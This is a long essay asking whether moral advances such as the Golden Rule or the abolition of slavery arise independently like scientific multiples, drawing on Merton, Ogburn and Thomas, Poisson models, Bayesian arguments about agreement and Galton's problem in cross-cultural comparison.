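# Are Moral Advances Discovered Independently, as Scientific Results Are?

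## The question and the rival explanations

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz both invented calculus, the mathematics of continuous change. Newton began his version in 1666 but kept most of it in manuscript. Leibniz began in 1674 and published first, in 1684. Their supporters later fought over whether Leibniz had copied Newton, but historians now agree that each man developed the method independently. Sociologists have counted a great many such cases in science.

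Moral ideas may have a similar history. Teachers in ancient China, India and Judea each taught a version of the rule that people should treat others as they would wish to be treated. Over the past two and a half centuries, nearly every state has outlawed slavery. Perhaps separate peoples discovered these principles independently, as Newton and Leibniz discovered calculus. Or perhaps they copied one another, found the same solutions to shared problems, or agreed by chance.

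### What would count as a moral multiple

The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, used "multiples" for similar discoveries that scientists make independently, even years apart. A singleton is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, happened only once. Merton thought a discovery became virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools had accumulated and enough investigators had turned to the problem. The calculus fits this account, since Kepler, Cavalieri and others had been working on areas and volumes for decades before Newton and Leibniz started.

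Two discoverers are independent if neither learned the result from the other, directly or through a go-between. They may still have read the same books and worried about the same problems. Merton took multiple discoveries as proof that scientists far apart respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. Even so, independence can be hard to establish. Leibniz admitted late in life that he had seen some of Newton's papers in 1676, and in 1849 an editor found extracts from a Newton manuscript in Leibniz's handwriting. Historians could weigh that evidence against Leibniz's own dated notes, but they have no such notes from Confucius.

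The nearest moral counterpart to the calculus is the Golden Rule. In *The Blank Slate*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2003) compared morality with mathematics. Any creature that can grasp "two" and addition will find that two and one make three, so we expect similar arithmetic from different cultures or even different planets. Pinker suggested that we might expect similar morality too. He listed rediscoveries of the rule in Leviticus and the Sanskrit epic the Mahabharata, and by Hillel, Jesus, Confucius, the Stoics, Hobbes, Rousseau, Locke and Kant.

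Some entries on that list are not independent. Hillel and Jesus were Jews who knew Leviticus, and Kant had read Rousseau closely. Perhaps three or four separate origins remain, and it is doubtful whether they are origins of the same thing. The philosopher Nathan Cofnas, in *The Golden Rule* (2022), points out that the verse in Leviticus concerns the "sons of your people", and that most rabbinic commentators took the "fellow" whom it commands people to love to be a fellow Jew. He adds that Hindu commentators gave the rule little attention compared with non-violence and the duties of caste. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* also notes that the rule covered only a narrow circle of people in the cultures where it arose. Mathematicians can translate Newton's notation into Leibniz's and back, but nobody can translate between Leviticus and the Analects in that way. A looser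 description of the rule, such as "consider how your act would feel to the other person", strengthens the case that several cultures discovered the same thing, but it also makes the discovery less substantial.

A moral advance is a change in moral belief or practice that most people now judge an improvement. *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, explains that calling a change progress means things are better than they were, though they may still be bad. Many philosophers think the abolition of slavery is such a clear case that it needs no argument. The philosopher Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), adds the emancipation of women and the disappearance of foot-binding and duelling.

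Sauer also distinguishes narrow progress, in which people's moral concepts or capacities improve, from wide progress, which includes any morally desirable change, such as a fall in infant mortality. He wants to play down the distinction, but it matters in a search for moral multiples because a medical discovery can reduce infant mortality without anyone having a new moral thought. Sauer suspects that people more often advance by living up to values they already hold than by finding new ones. If he is right, the moral analogue of the calculus will often be a new application of an accepted rule, made when somebody notices that the rule also covers a group everyone has left out.

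Convergence is broader than multiple discovery. Separate societies or minds converge when they come to hold the same view, whatever the cause. Two societies converge if they reason their way to the same conclusion independently, but also if one converts the other by force.

### Ideas, movements and institutions

A moral advance can appear at three levels. Someone states an idea, people organize a movement for it, and it may eventually become an institution in law or custom. These levels can have quite different histories. The distinction matters little in mathematics, since a theorem holds whether or not anybody campaigns for it.

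Impartial concern for all human beings is a fair candidate for a multiple. In China's Warring States period, the philosopher Mozi taught that Heaven regards all people alike, and that we should therefore care about everyone as we care about ourselves. About two thousand years later, a group of Anglican theologians, including George Berkeley in 1712 and John Gay in 1731, argued that a good God must want the happiness of all mankind and that our duty is to promote it. On Cofnas's reading, both schools arrived at real impartiality between human beings by reasoning from the outlook of a deity. But even if an idea has two independent origins, an institution based on it may have only one. The Confucians who came to dominate Chinese philosophy rejected Mozi's doctrine, and Mohism had little direct influence on the later tradition. If a modern Chinese law gives all persons equal standing, Mozi is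 an unlikely source for it, and a foreign constitution is a more likely one.

### Four explanations

**Truth-tracking.** People may converge on a moral view because their judgement responds to what is morally true, as mathematicians converge on a result because its proof is valid. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, whose argument Cofnas describes and disputes, give three conditions for relying on a moral intuition. It must seem self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers must independently agree, and there must be no plausible explanation of it as the product of evolution or another process that does not track moral truth. They think concern for the good of all meets these conditions. They argue that leading thinkers in the Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist traditions reached something like it, and that natural selection offers no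 obvious explanation for caring equally about strangers. Derek Parfit made a similar case for the Golden Rule.

**Shared conditions.** Similar economies, technologies, social problems or human psychology may produce similar norms without anyone perceiving a moral truth. Karl Marx held that a society's productive forces, meaning its material and technological resources, determine its other arrangements in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* also describes a more recent theory of this kind, by the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Early human groups lived in harsh conditions and depended on cooperation, which broke down whenever members ignored one another's interests. Kitcher calls these breakdowns "altruism failures" and thinks moral rules began as a remedy for them. Every group had this problem, which would explain why so many arrived at related rules.

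Cofnas explains the Golden Rule this way. Moral teachers everywhere want their pupils to cooperate, most pupils can empathize, and a competent teacher will eventually think of asking a pupil to imagine himself in the other person's place. This is a good reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, because their third condition requires them to rule out every process that doesn't track moral truth, and they examined hardly any besides natural selection.

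**Diffusion.** An idea or practice may spread from one society to another by teaching, imitation, trade, pressure or conquest. Moralizing religions, in which gods or a cosmic order reward and punish conduct towards other people, are an example. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan, whom Cofnas summarizes, argues that fear of a powerful and morally concerned god discouraged cheating, so that believers could live together in large communities of strangers. Those communities tended to expand and spread their religions. Billions of people can thus come to share an outlook that began in a few places. The number of places is disputed, especially for the Axial Age, Karl Jaspers's name for the centuries from 800 to 200 BCE, when he held that several Eurasian societies made similar breakthroughs.

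**Contingency.** The outcome may have depended on particular events or people, so that a modestly different history would have led to a different result. Slavery is the most troubling case. The historian Drescher called it "the perennial institution", as the Blog of the APA recalls, and people had thousands of years to think about it. Sauer raises the same difficulty for any theory that reasoning drives moral progress. Humans have been able to reason for a very long time, and influential people argued against bias long ago, so such a theory must explain why the great changes came only recently. One answer is that abolition needed an unlikely push, such as the campaign in Britain, and might have come much later without it. The late date of abolition does not by itself prove this, since the right economic or social conditions may also have come late.

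### Which explanations can hold together

Shared conditions and truth often both help explain why scientists independently reach the same result. Newton and Leibniz found the calculus within a decade or so of each other because they had inherited the same tools and faced the same problems, and their results agree because the mathematics is valid. People don't treat the social explanation as a reason to doubt the theorems.

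The philosopher Nicholas Smyth, in an argument described on the Blog of the APA, has offered a moral version of this combination. In the World Values Survey, a long-running poll that covers almost a hundred countries, support for free choice, equal opportunity and tolerance depends more on material security, education and access to information than on a society's religious tradition or location. Smyth observes that no one would expect insecurity, ignorance and isolation to help mathematics or science, and asks why they should help moral judgement. On this view, better conditions removed obstacles to seeing a truth. The argument depends on ethics resembling mathematics or science, which a reader may doubt. Security and schooling might also change what people want without improving their judgement.

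Shared conditions threaten the idea that a moral belief tracks the truth if they would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. Philosophers call this a debunking explanation. It removes a justification for the belief, because the fact that people hold it is then no evidence of its truth, but it does not show that the belief is false. Cofnas's account of the Golden Rule is an example, since teachers would have found the rule just as useful if there were no independent moral truths.

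Diffusion is also compatible with truth-tracking. Almost everyone who knows calculus, for example, learned it from a teacher. A society may adopt a foreign moral idea because its members find the arguments good or because they are under military threat, and historians can sometimes tell which from the record. But a society that borrowed an idea can't be counted as a second discoverer of it.

Contingency is the hardest explanation to combine with truth-tracking or shared conditions, because under either of those we would expect a slightly different history to reach the same result. They are still partly compatible, since the timing of a change can be a matter of luck even when the change itself is not. If Newton and Leibniz had both died young, someone else would very probably have developed calculus within a generation or two. Contingency is easy to combine with diffusion. If a moral change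 had one improbable origin and then spread successfully, most of the world would now agree on it, and we could not tell from a survey of present opinion whether it had been discovered once or many times.

### Why "advance" does not settle the matter

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. For a realist, slavery could be wrong in a society where nobody had ever objected to it. Moral antirealists deny that there are mind-independent moral truths. Some philosophers use "realism" for a weaker claim. *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, following Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, defines it as the view that moral claims can be true or false and that at least some of them are true. Someone who believes that moral truths depend on human attitudes could accept both parts of this view and still be an antirealist under the first definition.

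Moral progress does not by itself establish moral realism. Sauer gives the simplest form of the argument that it does: there is moral progress, moral progress requires moral facts, therefore there are moral facts. The second premise is the weak one, because things can improve without becoming truer, as wheels have since prehistory. Antirealists can hold that moral rules improve in a similar way, by getting better at what they are for, such as securing cooperation. This account has difficulties, since a society can cooperate smoothly by confining people to rigid roles, and it is not obvious how concern for animals or for severely disabled people helps cooperation. But it is a coherent account of progress that does not require moral facts.

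The people who judge a change to be an advance usually grew up in a society shaped by it. If slaveholding states had prevailed everywhere, their descendants might now count that as progress. Present agreement is some evidence about who is right, but calling a change an advance because people now agree with it adds no further evidence.

Realism also differs from truth-tracking. Sauer distinguishes the claim that moral facts make a change an improvement from the claim that they helped bring the change about. Only the second amounts to truth-tracking. A realist can consistently believe that slavery was always wrong and that it ended for reasons that had nothing to do with its wrongness. Evidence for diffusion or contingency therefore does not refute realism, but it does weaken the argument that realism is true because moral facts best explain convergence. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement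 and Arational Convergence*, attributes a version of that argument to the philosopher Michael Smith, who inferred from past agreement that rational and fully informed people would probably resolve their present disputes too. Hassan rejects the inference.

Sauer's own objection is that people everywhere have always shared their basic values, so there was never much diversity to converge from. He argues that this agreement counts against realism, because in a field with real facts to discover, such as physics, experts end up believing things that most people do not. This seems too strong as a general rule, since people agree about many plain facts. A realist may reply that the wrongness of cruelty is one of them.

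### Minds with another origin

The rival explanations attribute human agreement to moral truths, the human situation, contact between societies, or accidents of history. They therefore lead to different predictions about an artificial intelligence, which has no ancestors that had to cooperate to survive. In *Why It Is Rational To Be Good* (Persuasion, 2021), a later version of his argument, Pinker derives the Golden Rule from self-interest, social life, and the impartiality that rational discussion forces on anyone who wants others to take his demands seriously. He sets aside "disembodied rational angels" because real reasoners have evolved bodies and live in communities, but an AI system might reason very well without an evolved body or a community. Today's language models also learn from human writing, so when one endorses the Golden Rule, diffusion is the obvious explanation, and anyone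 who wants to claim an independent discovery has to exclude it first.

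## How often scientists make the same discovery independently

Two people discovered the calculus independently, but one famous case doesn't show how often this happens. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They took most of their cases from histories of science. Four observers, including Galileo, found sunspots in 1611. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office with the telephone by a few hours, as (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts, and the legal dispute lasted until 1879.

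According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place. It does not depend on any single inventor, although nobody can know it in advance. The preconditions are mostly earlier inventions. Once people had boats and steam engines, Ogburn thought, somebody was very likely to combine them. Need alone is rarely enough. Parents have always wanted to stop babies dying, but for most of history they had no medicine that worked. Ogburn supposed that the range of inborn ability in a population could stay the same over long periods, in which case a rise in the number of inventions must come from the growing stock of knowledge and tools rather than from cleverer inventors.

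Ogburn thought the wheel had very probably been invented only once. Archaeologists have since found ancient wheeled figurines in Mexico, made long before any known contact with Eurasia, so the wheel, his best example of a single invention, now seems to have been invented independently more than once.

Nobody knows what any such list is a sample of. The economist Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that these lists prove only that independent discovery is possible. A list of things invented only once would not settle how common it is either, because, as Ogburn pointed out, nobody has reason to invent something again once it is widely known.

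### Merton and the forestalled rivals

In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Robert Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, made independently by more than one scientist, and that singletons, made by only one, need a special explanation. Usually the explanation is that one scientist published first and the others stopped work after reading the paper. The historian Brooke calls singletons of this kind "forestalled multiples".

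Merton's best evidence concerns the English chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish, who left many of his findings unpublished when he died in 1810. *Classics in Historiography of Science* relates that later scientists made the same discoveries, which Cavendish had not preempted by publishing. This is close to an ideal test of whether others would have made a scientist's discoveries without him, though it involves only one man, who worked on some of the central problems of his day.

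Merton also argued from the way scientists behave. They rush into print, keep early results secret and fight over priority, which would make little sense if nobody else were likely to find the same thing. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Sigmund Freud showed an interest in who had been first, although Freud's biographer insisted that such questions bored Freud. Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments. Such behavior shows that scientists believe they have rivals, but they may overestimate the risk of being beaten to a discovery.

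Even great scientists make discoveries that others make independently. Merton counted at least 32 such discoveries by the physicist Lord Kelvin. Merton concluded that a genius is worth a large number of lesser scientists, who between them would eventually have made the same discoveries.

Merton's theory is hard to test because it treats each apparent counterexample as a hidden confirmation. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) reports critics' complaint that the theory doesn't explain singletons, the discoveries made only once. Merton conceded that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that remain poorly identified. Historians know who solved a problem, but they usually don't know how many people tried and failed.

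### Chance and the Poisson model

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price modeled scientists as a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching up to pick one of a thousand apples on a tree. The apples are the discoveries available at a given time. Some men get an apple to themselves, some reach for an apple and find another man's hand already on it, and some apples stay on the tree.

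The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting rare and independent events, gives the proportion of available discoveries that scientists make any given number of times. If they make each discovery $\mu$ times on average, the probability that they make a particular one exactly $k$ times is $e^{-\mu}\mu^k/k!$. With an average of one, they make 37% of the available discoveries once, make 26% more than once, and miss the other 37%. Multiples are therefore 42% of the discoveries that they do make.

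On this model, a thousand available discoveries would yield 264 multiples. The collection that Merton used also contains 264, so the two can be compared.

| Number of independent discoverers | Expected among 1,000 available discoveries | Cases in Merton's collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
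| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

The model fits Merton's data well for discoveries made by up to four people, but poorly beyond that. Merton had eleven cases with six or more discoverers, compared with the model's prediction of about one.

If the model is roughly right, multiples can be common without any particular discovery being inevitable. The same assumptions that make 42% of discoveries multiples also leave more than a third of the available discoveries unmade. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who studied the fit more closely in 1978, emphasized the role of chance. A Poisson distribution arises when there are many attempts and each has a small probability of success. Suppose a hundred researchers each have a 1% chance of solving a problem. On average one of them will solve it, but there is a 37% chance that all hundred fail. To reduce that chance to 5%, the average would have to rise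 to three solutions, and 84% of the discoveries made would then be multiples.

But the 37% comes from the model, not from observation, because nobody can count the discoveries that people miss. Statistical models that agree about the proportions of double and triple discoveries can disagree about how many are missed. Unlike the blindfolded apple pickers, real scientists also read journals and turn to something else when a rival publishes. Merton therefore thought that the visible multiples are only a fraction of the potential ones.

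### Counting with a denominator

Clancy reviews several later attempts to estimate what share of all discoveries are multiples. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, and 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. This is weaker support for Merton than it sounds, because the risk on any one project was small. Only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project if the average project was half finished. That is compatible with the 63% figure, since a scientist who ran that risk on forty projects would have about a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

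Structural biology, which works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, provides a cleaner test. Researchers normally deposit a finished model in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could therefore see when two teams had completed similar work without either having read the other's paper. They found independent discovery in 2.9% of proteins from 1999 to 2017. Painter and colleagues, also in Clancy's review, looked at 3,488 new technical words in evolutionary medicine. They found that 197 of them (5.6%) were introduced by more than one paper in the same year, though some of those papers may share an author.

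The figure for patents is much lower. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to whoever had invented first, so the patent office had to investigate when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 such disputes between 1998 and 2014, equal to 0.02% of the about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period.

Clancy uses the academic figures to estimate what would happen if a discoverer dropped out. If somebody else has a constant 2% to 3% chance of publishing the idea each year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is between 54% and 67%. On these figures, the typical discovery is far from inevitable, at least within a working lifetime. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance is the same for every idea and does not rise as related knowledge accumulates, though Ogburn would have expected it to rise.

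That last assumption matters a lot, because people who study only important inventions get the opposite result. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, by the legal scholar Lemley, cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, almost all of which two or more teams had invented at nearly the same time. It adds that the inventions made by only one team often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. Part of the gap arises because "the telephone" is a broad heading, whereas patent lawyers draft claims narrowly to avoid overlapping with anyone else's. But importance probably explains much of it too, because a problem that everyone recognizes as important attracts many more people than most proteins do.

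The largest study of multiples fits this explanation. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, began with more than 40 million journal articles and a measure called the disruption index. For each article, they count the later papers that cite it but none of its references, and subtract the number that cite both. They then divide by the number of later papers that cite the article, its references or both. A high score means that later authors cite the article instead of the work it built on. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which displaced an incorrect model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey, scores 0.88.

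Li and colleagues then selected 12,564 articles with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and treated each group that had displaced the same predecessor as a multiple. The sizes of these multiples followed a long-tailed distribution, in which very large groups are much more common than the Poisson model predicts. They found the same shape in Merton's 264 cases, in 1,434 that Simonton had collected, and in 880 from the Protein Data Bank.

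The method is better at finding shared problems than shared discoveries. Li and colleagues support it by showing that a high-scoring article and its main predecessor belong to the same field 62% of the time, against 1.5% by chance, but these fields are as broad as molecular biology. Two papers can replace the same old theory with different new ones. The method also doesn't establish that the researchers worked independently. One of the highlighted examples pairs Watson and Crick with Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, who published on DNA in the same year. Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data, so this is not a multiple by the usual definition.

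The long tail itself is harder to dismiss, since it also appears in collections compiled by hand. Li and colleagues think it supports Merton's belief that discoveries are inevitable. It could equally mean that some discoveries are nearly inevitable and most are not. Suppose nine problems in ten attract so little effort that scientists solve each 0.1 times on average, while they solve each of the remaining problems 9.1 times. The overall average is still one, but scientists miss 81% of the available discoveries instead of 37%, and almost every solution to a popular problem is a multiple. This would reconcile Lemley's findings on technologies with Hill and Stein's findings on proteins.

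### Whether the discoveries are the same

All these counts depend on judging that two people found the same thing, which Ogburn and Thomas knew was a weakness. They listed Immanuel Kant and Pierre-Simon Laplace together for the origin of the solar system, though they remarked that Laplace had worked it out in more scientific detail. They left out the circulation of the blood because its two claimants had contributed such different things. Ione also notes the objection that, on close inspection, some cases fit the idea of a multiple better than others.

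The historian Thomas Kuhn made the best-known version of this criticism in *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959). Ogburn and Thomas had credited the conservation of energy to five men. Kuhn counted twelve who had grasped some essential part of it between about 1830 and 1850, and found that hardly any two had said the same thing. Some had measured how much heat a given amount of work produces, while others had a general conviction that all natural forces are one. Kuhn thought these were separate elements that physicists soon afterwards combined into the theory, and that they look like a dozen discoveries of it only to someone who already knows the finished theory.

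Kuhn's objection is convincing for energy, and it probably rules out a fair number of entries on the older lists. It is much weaker where the discoverers left exact statements. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out as numbers get larger. We don't need hindsight to see that they proved the same thing, because mathematicians had written down the statement long before either man proved it.

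The logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing are an even better example of independent discovery, because their ideas looked very different but can be proved equivalent. The German mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given logical formula is valid. In 1936 Church showed that no such procedure exists, using a notation for functions called the lambda calculus. Turing independently reached the same answer by imagining a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. When he learned of Church's result, he added an appendix to his own paper outlining a proof that their two definitions of a mechanical procedure are equivalent.

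Experimental science falls somewhere between the case of Church and Turing and that of the pioneers of energy. The management scholar Michaël Bikard, whose work Clancy also reviews, relied on other scientists to judge whether two results were the same. He searched the biomedical database PubMed for pairs of papers that later authors regularly cite together in the same brackets, and found 10,927. The paired papers use similar wording and often appeared side by side in the same journal issue. Bikard says in an article for INSEAD Knowledge that some of these "paper twins" are more identical than others. His method misses papers that few people cite, so it can't reliably measure how often scientists make the same discovery, but it shows that specialists often regard two results as the same.

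### What scientific multiples depend on

Scientists who make the same discovery usually start from shared knowledge, and when they stop sharing it, their work becomes less similar. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and conferences between the two sides largely stopped. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, who found that scientists' citations to work from the other side fell by 85% from the pre-war level. The titles of papers from the two sides also became less similar each year until the fighting ended. The Cold War had a similar effect on mathematics. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent twenty years stuck on a problem, asking everyone in the country who might be able to help, and then learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such questions.

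Looking for multiples is difficult because the more two discoverers have read in common, the less surprising their agreement is. But if they are completely isolated, they are less likely to work on the same things. Newton and Leibniz, for example, had inherited the same mathematics. If two ancient peoples with no books in common arrived at the same moral rule, something else must have led them to it, such as a problem that all human groups have.

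A shared problem also has to be definite enough for people to recognize a solution. Hilbert's question was exact, and two people answered it within months of each other. Seventeenth-century sailors had an urgent and well-known need to find their longitude at sea, which led Newton and others to study the motion of the Moon. But Newton could make no progress until he had a theory of gravitation, and even then the available measurements were too rough.

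The number of people searching also matters. Merton warned that if governments funded only one team per problem to avoid "wasteful duplication", they might lose the discovery altogether. In Moscow, Andrey Kolmogorov trained generations of gifted students in probability and related subjects. American mathematicians had no equivalent school and did far less in those fields than their numbers would suggest.

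Finally, scientists need a way to check what they have found. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier both calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there must be another planet, and in 1846 an astronomer in Berlin found Neptune near the spot Le Verrier had given. Without a check of this kind, independent agreement is a weaker sign of truth, because people can also make the same mistake independently. Merton acknowledged that this happens, and Ogburn and Thomas's list includes examples. It credits Goethe and Lorenz Oken with the discovery that the skull is made of modified vertebrae, and Erasmus Darwin and Jean-Baptiste Lamarck with the theory that organisms inherit characteristics their parents acquired during life. Biologists have since rejected the first idea, and the second as a general account of heredity.

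A claim that some moral advance was a multiple should meet the same standard. It needs a statement of the idea precise enough that two versions can be compared, and evidence that neither party learned it from the other. It would also help to know what the parties had inherited in common, whether they were trying to solve the same problem, and how many other people had tried. That number is hard to judge in ethics. Millions of intelligent people lived with slavery for thousands of years, but few of them can have been looking for an alternative if they did not regard it as a problem. Checking whether a moral idea is right is harder still. A community can find out whether a rule keeps the peace, and a philosopher can find out whether an argument survives objections, but neither has a test comparable to the telescope observation in Berlin.

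## When agreement between societies is evidence of truth

People have often treated agreement as evidence for a moral or religious claim. The Elizabethan theologian Richard Hooker held that certain moral principles are obviously binding, and appealed to mankind's general acceptance of them. *Common Consent Arguments for the Existence of God*, an encyclopedia entry, lists Cicero among those who argued this way for a god. Later philosophers mostly dismissed the argument as a fallacy, but in 1998 Loren Meierding restated it using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, and concluded that it is a valid inductive argument.

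Agreement can raise the probability that a claim is true only if the parties judged it at least partly independently and were more likely to accept it if it was true than if it was false.

### Witnesses who agree

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis described the basic case in 1946. Several unreliable witnesses who have not spoken to one another tell the same story. We wouldn't believe any one of them alone, but they could have made up so many different stories that it would be a remarkable accident if they had all made up the same one. Lewis compared this to drawing the only white marble from a large heap several times in a row.

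Lewis thought that each witness must have at least a little credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour denied this in 1985, arguing that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will establish the truth of their story even when each report is worthless alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains why most philosophers now side with Lewis. Call the claim $A$ and the two reports of it $E_1$ and $E_2$. The reports are conditionally independent if, once we know whether $A$ is true, one report tells us nothing more about the other:

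$P(E_2 \mid E_1, A) = P(E_2 \mid A)$ and $P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A) = P(E_2 \mid \neg A)$.

A report is worthless on its own if it doesn't change the probability of the claim, so that $P(A \mid E_1) = P(A)$. Michael Huemer argued in 1997 that two such reports are still worthless when they agree, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002). This is because a worthless report is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it multiplies the odds by one, and so does each further worthless report.

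On this account, someone who is certain that moral judgement has no connection with moral truth has no reason to treat agreement between societies as evidence of moral truth, however many societies agree.

The proof doesn't cover every case, because witnesses can be independent in a looser sense. Suppose there are three equally likely suspects and a one-in-three chance that all the witnesses are honest. Otherwise they are all liars, and each names one of the two innocent suspects at random. If one witness names John, the probability that he is guilty stays at one third. If two witnesses name him, it rises to one half, because two liars would have disagreed half the time. Their agreement is evidence that the witnesses are honest, as well as evidence about John.

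Agreement between societies could similarly be a sign that human moral judgement is reliable, but only if unreliable judges tend to give different answers. If somebody had bribed all the liars to name John, their agreement would not be evidence that what they said was true.

### A worked example

Suppose five societies adopt the same norm. One hypothesis is that the norm is true and people's judgement tracks its truth, so each society has a 0.6 chance of adopting it. The alternative is that the norm is not true or people's judgement doesn't track its truth, and each society has a 0.2 chance of adopting it anyway. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any others.

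The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For one society it is 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3. If all five decided independently, we multiply their ratios and get $3^5$, or 243. We then multiply the prior odds by this ratio, using Bayes' theorem. If we began by giving the tracking hypothesis a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, we end with odds of 243 to 9, or a probability of about 96%.

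If four of the societies copied the first without considering the norm's merits, only one society judged those merits, so the ratio is 3 and the probability rises only to 25%. If some shared condition, such as a new way of farming, gave each society a 0.6 chance of adopting the norm whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%. The norm could still be true even if people adopted it for unrelated reasons.

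In practice we rarely know which of these cases we are in, and even a modest suspicion of a common cause greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the societies shared a condition of this kind. The likelihood ratio falls from 243 to about 5, and the final probability from 96% to 35%. Even if a hundred societies agreed, the probability would still be below 36%, because the shared condition would explain their agreement just as well as the truth would. Investigating the common cause is much more useful than finding more societies that agree. If we could reduce the chance of a shared condition to one in fifty, the original five societies would give a probability of 82%.

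Societies that borrow a norm may also judge it for themselves. Suppose a society that hears of the norm adopts it with probability 0.9 if it is true and tracked, and 0.6 otherwise, since the prestige of the source also encourages adoption. Each borrower then contributes a likelihood ratio of 1.5. One inventor and four such borrowers give a combined ratio of about 15 and a final probability of 63%. The borrowers' approval is therefore some evidence for the norm if they were free to refuse it.

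### Galton's problem

Anthropologists who compare societies risk counting copied customs as independent ones, a difficulty they call Galton's problem. After Edward Tylor compared the marriage customs of several hundred peoples, Francis Galton asked, in remarks published in 1889, how many of those peoples were independent. Some might have taken their customs from a common source, in which case Tylor had counted copies of one original as separate cases.

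Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) give the example of Tonga and Tuvalu in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*. The two countries are more than 1,500 kilometres apart, but they inherited similar languages and customs from a single Polynesian population over a thousand years ago. If both had the same rule about sharing food, it could easily have been invented once rather than twice.

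One remedy is to compare only societies that are far apart in both location and ancestry. Researchers compiled the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a list of 186 cultures, for this purpose. Using the sample leaves fewer cases, and some of the cultures in it are still connected.

Another remedy is to keep all the societies but estimate how similar shared ancestry and contact would make them. Researchers use a family tree of languages to trace the societies' descent, much as biologists use a family tree of species. Societies whose languages separated recently are likely to be alike for that reason alone, so a norm shared by twenty of them may count for little more than one case. Spatial controls similarly adjust for distance, because neighbours trade with and copy one another.

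Claessens and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data for 236 nations. They gave each nation two traits that had no effect on each other but tended to be similar among neighbours. A standard analysis should find a false connection about 5% of the time, but with strong clustering it did so 77% of the time. Comparing nations only within the same continent, a common precaution, reduced this to 35%, and modelling how similarity declines with distance reduced it to 23%. When the similarity came from shared ancestry instead, the standard analysis found a false connection 36% of the time, and accounting for the language tree removed the problem. When they reanalysed twelve published findings about national economies and values, the connection was no longer clear in six.

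This matters for Smyth's argument that security and education improve moral judgement, because that argument relies on the World Values Survey. Claessens and colleagues estimate that shared ancestry accounts for roughly half the differences between nations on one of the survey's two main scales of values, and about 80% on the other. The survey therefore has far fewer independent cases than countries.

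These corrections are least useful for recent moral change, because language trees record ancient descent but not the influence of missionaries, treaties or broadcasts. For instance, *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster 2019) points out that nearly every state endorses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and that they reached this position by negotiating at the United Nations. Corrections can also remove too much. Neighbouring societies share a climate and an economy as well as a history, so correcting for distance may hide a real effect of shared conditions. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) therefore warns against applying the same correction to every case.

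### Counting only the agreements

A society that considered a norm and did not adopt it is also evidence. In the worked example, a society has a 0.4 chance of not adopting the norm if the tracking hypothesis is right and a 0.8 chance if it is wrong, so each refusal halves the odds that the hypothesis is right. Eight refusals therefore cancel five independent adoptions. Reporting only the five adoptions gives a likelihood ratio of 243, but the ratio for the full record is slightly below 1.

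Lists of traditions that taught the Golden Rule have this weakness. Pinker named the places where people had stated the rule, but he didn't say how many traditions he had looked at. It would be hard to find out how many societies lacked the rule, because most societies in history left no writing, and the absence of a text doesn't show that a society rejected it.

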